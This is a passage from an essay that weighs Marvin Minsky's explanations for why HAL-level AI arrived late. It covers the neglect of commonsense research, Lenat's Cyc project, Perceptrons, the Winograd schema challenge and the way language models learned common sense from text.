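The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. Minsky's 1967 range starts where the most optimistic group's ends, so he was on the optimistic side of his profession but not at the extreme. The largest group expected to wait at least 25 years longer than his latest date. If he did say three to eight years in 1970, he was far outside the mainstream.

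The comparison is slightly unfair to him. Researchers may have become less optimistic in the five years between his forecast and the survey, and nobody asked the respondents how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* also points out that people tend to be more optimistic in public statements. AI Impacts counts 63 predictions in the survey and takes the survey as evidence that researchers did not keep saying, every year after Dartmouth, that AI was twenty years away. Researchers in Minsky's own laboratory may have stayed hopeful longer than most. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered finding "explosive growth" there when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. When he joined the laboratory a few years later, the problems were looking more difficult, and methods that worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger ones.

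### The condition he added later

Minsky's 1967 forecast was unconditional. In 1997 he in effect added a condition, saying that AI would have come within a generation if enough people had kept working on the right things. He later added others. He told NOVA that the founders' timetable could have held, but that the great laboratories had disappeared, companies could not wait ten years for a profit and universities had no posts for his students. In 2014 he blamed "a lack of economic and human resources", according to BBVA Foundation's *‘2001’ and artificial intelligence* (2018). McCarthy's estimate of four to four hundred years, as Minsky remembered it, applied only if researchers worked really hard.

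Forecasting when a field will solve a problem includes forecasting what its researchers will do. Minsky was unusually well placed to judge that, because he helped run one of the three main groups. So even if his diagnosis was entirely correct, the 1967 forecast was still a miss. He had also made the complaint well before Stork's book. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article in which Minsky and Roger Schank argue that expert systems rested largely on 20-year-old techniques, and that real advances would have to wait for breakthroughs in programming.

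In 1995 Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, explained the same change of direction differently. He wrote that AI moved from general problem-solving to expert programs during the 1970s partly because building general systems was "very hard". If Nilsson was right, researchers neglected general intelligence partly because they had tried to build it and got stuck, and Minsky's mistake in 1967 was to underestimate the problem. McCarthy gave a similar explanation in 2006 for why the Dartmouth workshop had not lived up to his expectations, saying that AI was harder than its founders had thought. But when NOVA's interviewer suggested to Minsky that building intelligence had proved pretty difficult, he replied that he didn't think it was so hard.

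## What commonsense research and later AI systems showed

If building intelligence was as manageable as Minsky thought, the field mainly lacked effort, and the history of commonsense research should show that researchers put little effort into it.

### How much work there was

Common sense was a goal of AI research almost from the start. In a 1959 paper, John McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker, which he never completed. It would store everyday facts as sentences of formal logic and deduce from them what to do. In his example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. Given some facts about walking, cars and driving, the program should conclude that he ought to walk to his car and drive there.

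Minsky thought logic was too rigid for commonsense reasoning. In ordinary logic a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion, so a program that has deduced that a certain bird can fly cannot take this back on learning that the bird is a penguin. In 1974 he proposed frames instead. A frame is a packet of knowledge about a familiar kind of situation, with default values that hold unless something contradicts them. A frame for a child's birthday party would supply a cake and presents even if a story mentioned neither. Minsky's criticism also pushed logicians to develop systems that allow exceptions. The idea of frames owed something to his block-building robot. *Examining the Society of Mind* reports that the robot could rarely make out an object's shape by vision alone and also needed knowledge of what it was likely to see.

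Most researchers did retreat from the problem in the 1970s. American Heritage (2001) describes a field that could not get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does, and that narrowed its aims as it reached dead ends. McCarthy gave a similar account to the journalist Clive Thompson, whose 2001 article is excerpted in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, saying that a lot of people got very discouraged and many "just gave up". This supports Minsky's claim that researchers retreated, but the discouragement McCarthy remembered does not fit Minsky's explanation that they were overconfident.

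Cyc, the best-known commonsense project, gives some idea of how small the remaining effort was. In November 1995, Lenat reported that it had taken a person-century of work since 1984, or about nine full-time people a year. By 2002 it had cost about $60 million, including $25 million from the military. The Digital Equipment Corporation used XCON, a narrow expert system, to configure computer orders, and it reportedly saved the company $40 million a year. At that rate, XCON saved as much in 18 months as Cyc had cost in 18 years, so a company could prefer expert systems for financial reasons without being overconfident.

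Starting in 2000, Push Singh's Open Mind project at MIT tried a cheaper method, asking volunteers on the web to type in everyday facts in plain English. Singh, Minsky and the philosopher Aaron Sloman also held a two-day symposium in the Virgin Islands on how to build a machine with common sense. They reported in 2004 that most researchers had retreated from that aim. The participants argued at length about where to begin. Some thought a simulated world of blocks contained too little, while others thought even this world would require hundreds of thousands or millions of pieces of knowledge. Ben Kuipers worried that if they started from a practical application, somebody would find tricks that worked well enough and the group would learn nothing general. Most of the participants eventually agreed to start with the blocks world.

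Minsky was largely right that few people worked on common sense, although some had been doing so since 1959 and others had left the field because they were stuck.

### Cyc as a trial of the remedy

If more work on common sense would have brought HAL sooner, Lenat's Cyc project should show some sign of it. Lenat consulted Minsky and the computer scientist Alan Kay before he began. He then estimated that the job would take 20 years and tens of millions of dollars, with a 10 to 20 percent chance of success.

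Cyc stores knowledge as assertions in a logical language, and programs called inference engines combine them to reach new ones. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives an example from a system for detecting insider trading. Cyc had information from an organisational chart that two people sat next to each other several years earlier. It also had a general rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. In outline, an inference engine puts the two names into the rule and concludes that these two people know each other. Other rules can then use that conclusion, for instance to work out who might have passed on a secret. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, stress that the whole chain of reasoning stays available, so a person can check where each step came from.

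Finding the rules was the hard part. Lenat's team began by encoding encyclopedia articles, then realised that Cyc needed the knowledge the articles leave out. One of their test passages was "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." To understand it, a reader has to know about death and war, and that people can have mixed feelings about an enemy. Cyc also once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. The team had encoded the fact that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that melting destroys a statue.

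Reasoning over so many assertions was also slow. The team wrote more than a thousand specialised inference engines, and in 2010 switched off its most general engine because Cyc ran faster without it.

Around 1990 Lenat thought Cyc would know enough to teach itself by about 1995, but it never did. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes an essay in which Yuxi Liu puts the total at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and concludes that the project failed. That is about seven dollars an assertion and an average of 50 people for 40 years. Cyc did find customers among banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies, but its known uses were much like those of ordinary expert systems.

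Other assessments since Lenat's death in 2023 are kinder. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, calls him the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, considers Cyc "a magnificent experiment" that showed, if nothing else, the need to go beyond logic. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) endorses Lenat's belief in commonsense reasoning but describes Cyc's reception outside his company as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed.

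That secrecy makes Cyc a poor test of its approach. Wolfram hoped for years to try it and never could, and Lenat eventually admitted he had worried that Wolfram would think it was "bogus". The company published no systematic evaluation of what Cyc knew. Outsiders can tell that 2,000 person-years of this approach did not produce HAL, but they can't tell how close it came.

Minsky's defenders can also reply that Cyc, a single project built by hand, was not the varied programme he wanted. Wolfram recalls that around 1988 Minsky seemed unconvinced by Cyc's technical design, though he thought it one of the few AI projects that made any sense. In a draft of *The Turing Option*, Minsky's science fiction novel with Harry Harrison, a robot contains a knowledge base called CYC-9 but also needs different kinds of subgoals for different problems. At the symposium, Minsky described a six-layer machine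 that could change methods whenever one failed. Its layers ranged from simple reflexes to judging its own conduct against its ideals. Sloman later proposed testing such machines on a series of small scenes. In the first, a person climbs a ladder to fetch a box from a shelf. In later ones, the ladder is in the wrong place or has loose rungs, and the machine must explain why nobody should climb it.

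Nobody built Minsky's machine on a scale that would test it. *Examining the Society of Mind* says there had been few attempts to implement even his earlier theory, partly because he presented it in fragments. Cyc's failure therefore does not refute his programme, but there is also no evidence that the programme would have worked. Cyc also had a thousand specialised engines, so it was more varied than this defence suggests.

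### How machines learned common sense from text

Machines did acquire a great deal of common sense, but by another route. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its connection strengths start out random. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then slightly adjusts the strengths to make the actual next word more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Companies then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions.

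Suppose a story mentions a wine glass rolling off a table onto a stone floor. A language model will usually predict the next word better if it assigns "shattered" a higher probability than "bounced", so training strengthens the connections that produce that ranking. Nobody has to enter the fact that glass is brittle. Lenat was right that writers leave common sense out, but what they write depends on it, and a network can learn the pattern from enough text. Wolfram suspects that language models could now generate many of the statements that people entered into Cyc. He takes their success as strong evidence that common sense does not have to rest on structured logic, although he adds that a model may be much less efficient than a symbolic system, and perhaps less reliable.

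A language model begins with no knowledge and learns grammar and everyday facts together, which is close to the "baby machine" that Minsky dismissed. This also contradicts Lenat, who argued in 1989 that a machine that knows very little cannot learn much right away, so people had to enter the knowledge by hand first. Lenat underestimated the effect of quantity, since a model trains on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

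Minsky had long doubted neural networks. In *Perceptrons* (1969), he and Papert proved limits on a simple kind of network. Its output unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold can make the unit switch on when exactly one of two inputs is on and stay off otherwise. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, each weight must be greater than *t* so that either input is enough by itself. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* cannot be negative. But then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so the unit also switches on when both inputs are on. A network with an extra layer of units in the middle can solve the problem, but in 1969 there was no widely known way to train one.

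Many neural network researchers later blamed the book for the loss of interest and funding in the 1970s. Minsky and Papert replied in a 1988 edition that the work had already stalled for lack of theory. Whoever is right, no computer of the 1970s could have run anything like today's language models, so any ideas the book delayed would have had to wait for better hardware anyway. The book still weakens Minsky's complaint about neglect, because he had helped make the approach that eventually worked unfashionable.

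### The Winograd schema test

In 2010 Hector Levesque proposed a test that seemed impossible to pass without common sense. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, and this changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", it means the suitcase. Readers see this at once because they know a thing has to be smaller than its container.

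The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A crude rule such as picking the nearest noun gets one version right and the other wrong, so it averages 50 percent, the same as guessing. The designers also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by word association. They would reject a sentence in which a racing car passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.

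At a 2016 Winograd schema contest, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score, 57.1 percent, to 2018. Kocijan's team reached 72.5 percent in May 2019, and another group reached 90.1 percent in November. The best programs were language models trained first on large amounts of text and then on problems of this kind. The test's designers had expected people to score close to 100 percent, but Kocijan and colleagues considered the test defeated. The same year, Lenat wrote to Wolfram offering to team up on "knocking the Winograd sentence pairs out of the park". His company never published a score for Cyc.

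Kocijan and colleagues, who include some of the test's designers, concluded that passing it does not show an ability to do commonsense reasoning. Douglas Hofstadter had raised a similar objection before programs passed the test, warning Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem without solving understanding. The objection is a good one against a program specially trained on pronouns, but much weaker against later models, which answer these and thousands of other kinds of questions without special training.

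Critics have since concentrated on reliability. In January 2023, Lenat complained to Wolfram that language models train on "CONVINCINGNESS rather than CORRECTNESS" and sent him a math word problem that ChatGPT had got wrong. In an obituary reproduced in Dignity Memorial's *Douglas Lenat*, the AI researcher Ken Forbus says chatbots think a nail hammered into a wall should be vertical. Both examples come from 2023, and leading models now solve ordinary word problems easily. *Building Trustworthy AI* makes a more lasting complaint, that AI systems still lack robustness. It also says that putting more resources into these models improves results only marginally, but their progress since then has contradicted this claim.

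### HAL beside the systems of 2026

By late 2026, computers could do nearly everything on the list that defines HAL-level AI. Chess programs surpassed the best human players long ago. General-purpose AI models can hold spoken conversations on almost any subject without requiring people to pause between words. They can describe a photograph of an unfamiliar scene, which Stork had expected to be among the last mental tasks that computers would do well. They can also plan, for example by dividing a large programming job into parts, working through them and correcting mistakes along the way.

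In 1997 Garfinkel found that no single system could manage even HAL's vision. One model can now handle most of HAL's abilities, though specialised programs still play much better chess. People still dispute whether such models have general understanding. Judged by what they can do, they have a good deal of it. Like HAL, though, they are not entirely reliable, and they sometimes make things up and state them with confidence.

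### What this means for the explanations of 1997

Kurzweil's explanation fits the timing best. Fluent language models appeared around 2020, when he had expected computers to match the brain's raw speed, though nobody built them by copying a brain.

Wolfram was right that AI developers didn't need the details of the brain, but it is less clear that they found the basic ideas he thought were missing. Language models get complicated behaviour from a simple training procedure, much like the systems he studied, but in 2023 he was still hoping for a science that would explain how the models work. Lenat was right that a machine needs a vast stock of everyday knowledge, but people did not have to enter it first, as he had thought. In their 2023 paper, he and Marcus proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc.

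The strongest argument for Minsky's explanation is that common sense was what AI lacked. Programs that conversed or described scenes stayed narrow until models had broad knowledge of the everyday world, much as his diagnosis implied. Those models can also use calculators and other programs for tasks they do badly, a modest version of the mixture of methods he wanted.

The case against Minsky is that the field was held back by a lack of computing power and data, and that machine learning supplied the rest. Extra researchers in 1975 would have had neither the computers they needed nor anything like the web to take text from. The breakthrough also came from the sort of practical, commercial work that Minsky blamed for HAL's absence, rather than from a return to general principles. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested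 it mainly on machine translation. Developers trained such networks on chips descended from those made for video games.

Minsky's defenders could still argue that a better theory would have needed far less computing. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the language that a model needs, so a more efficient method exists, at least in the brain. Cyc cannot show whether more researchers in the 1970s would have found one, because Lenat did not believe there was an elegant method to find.
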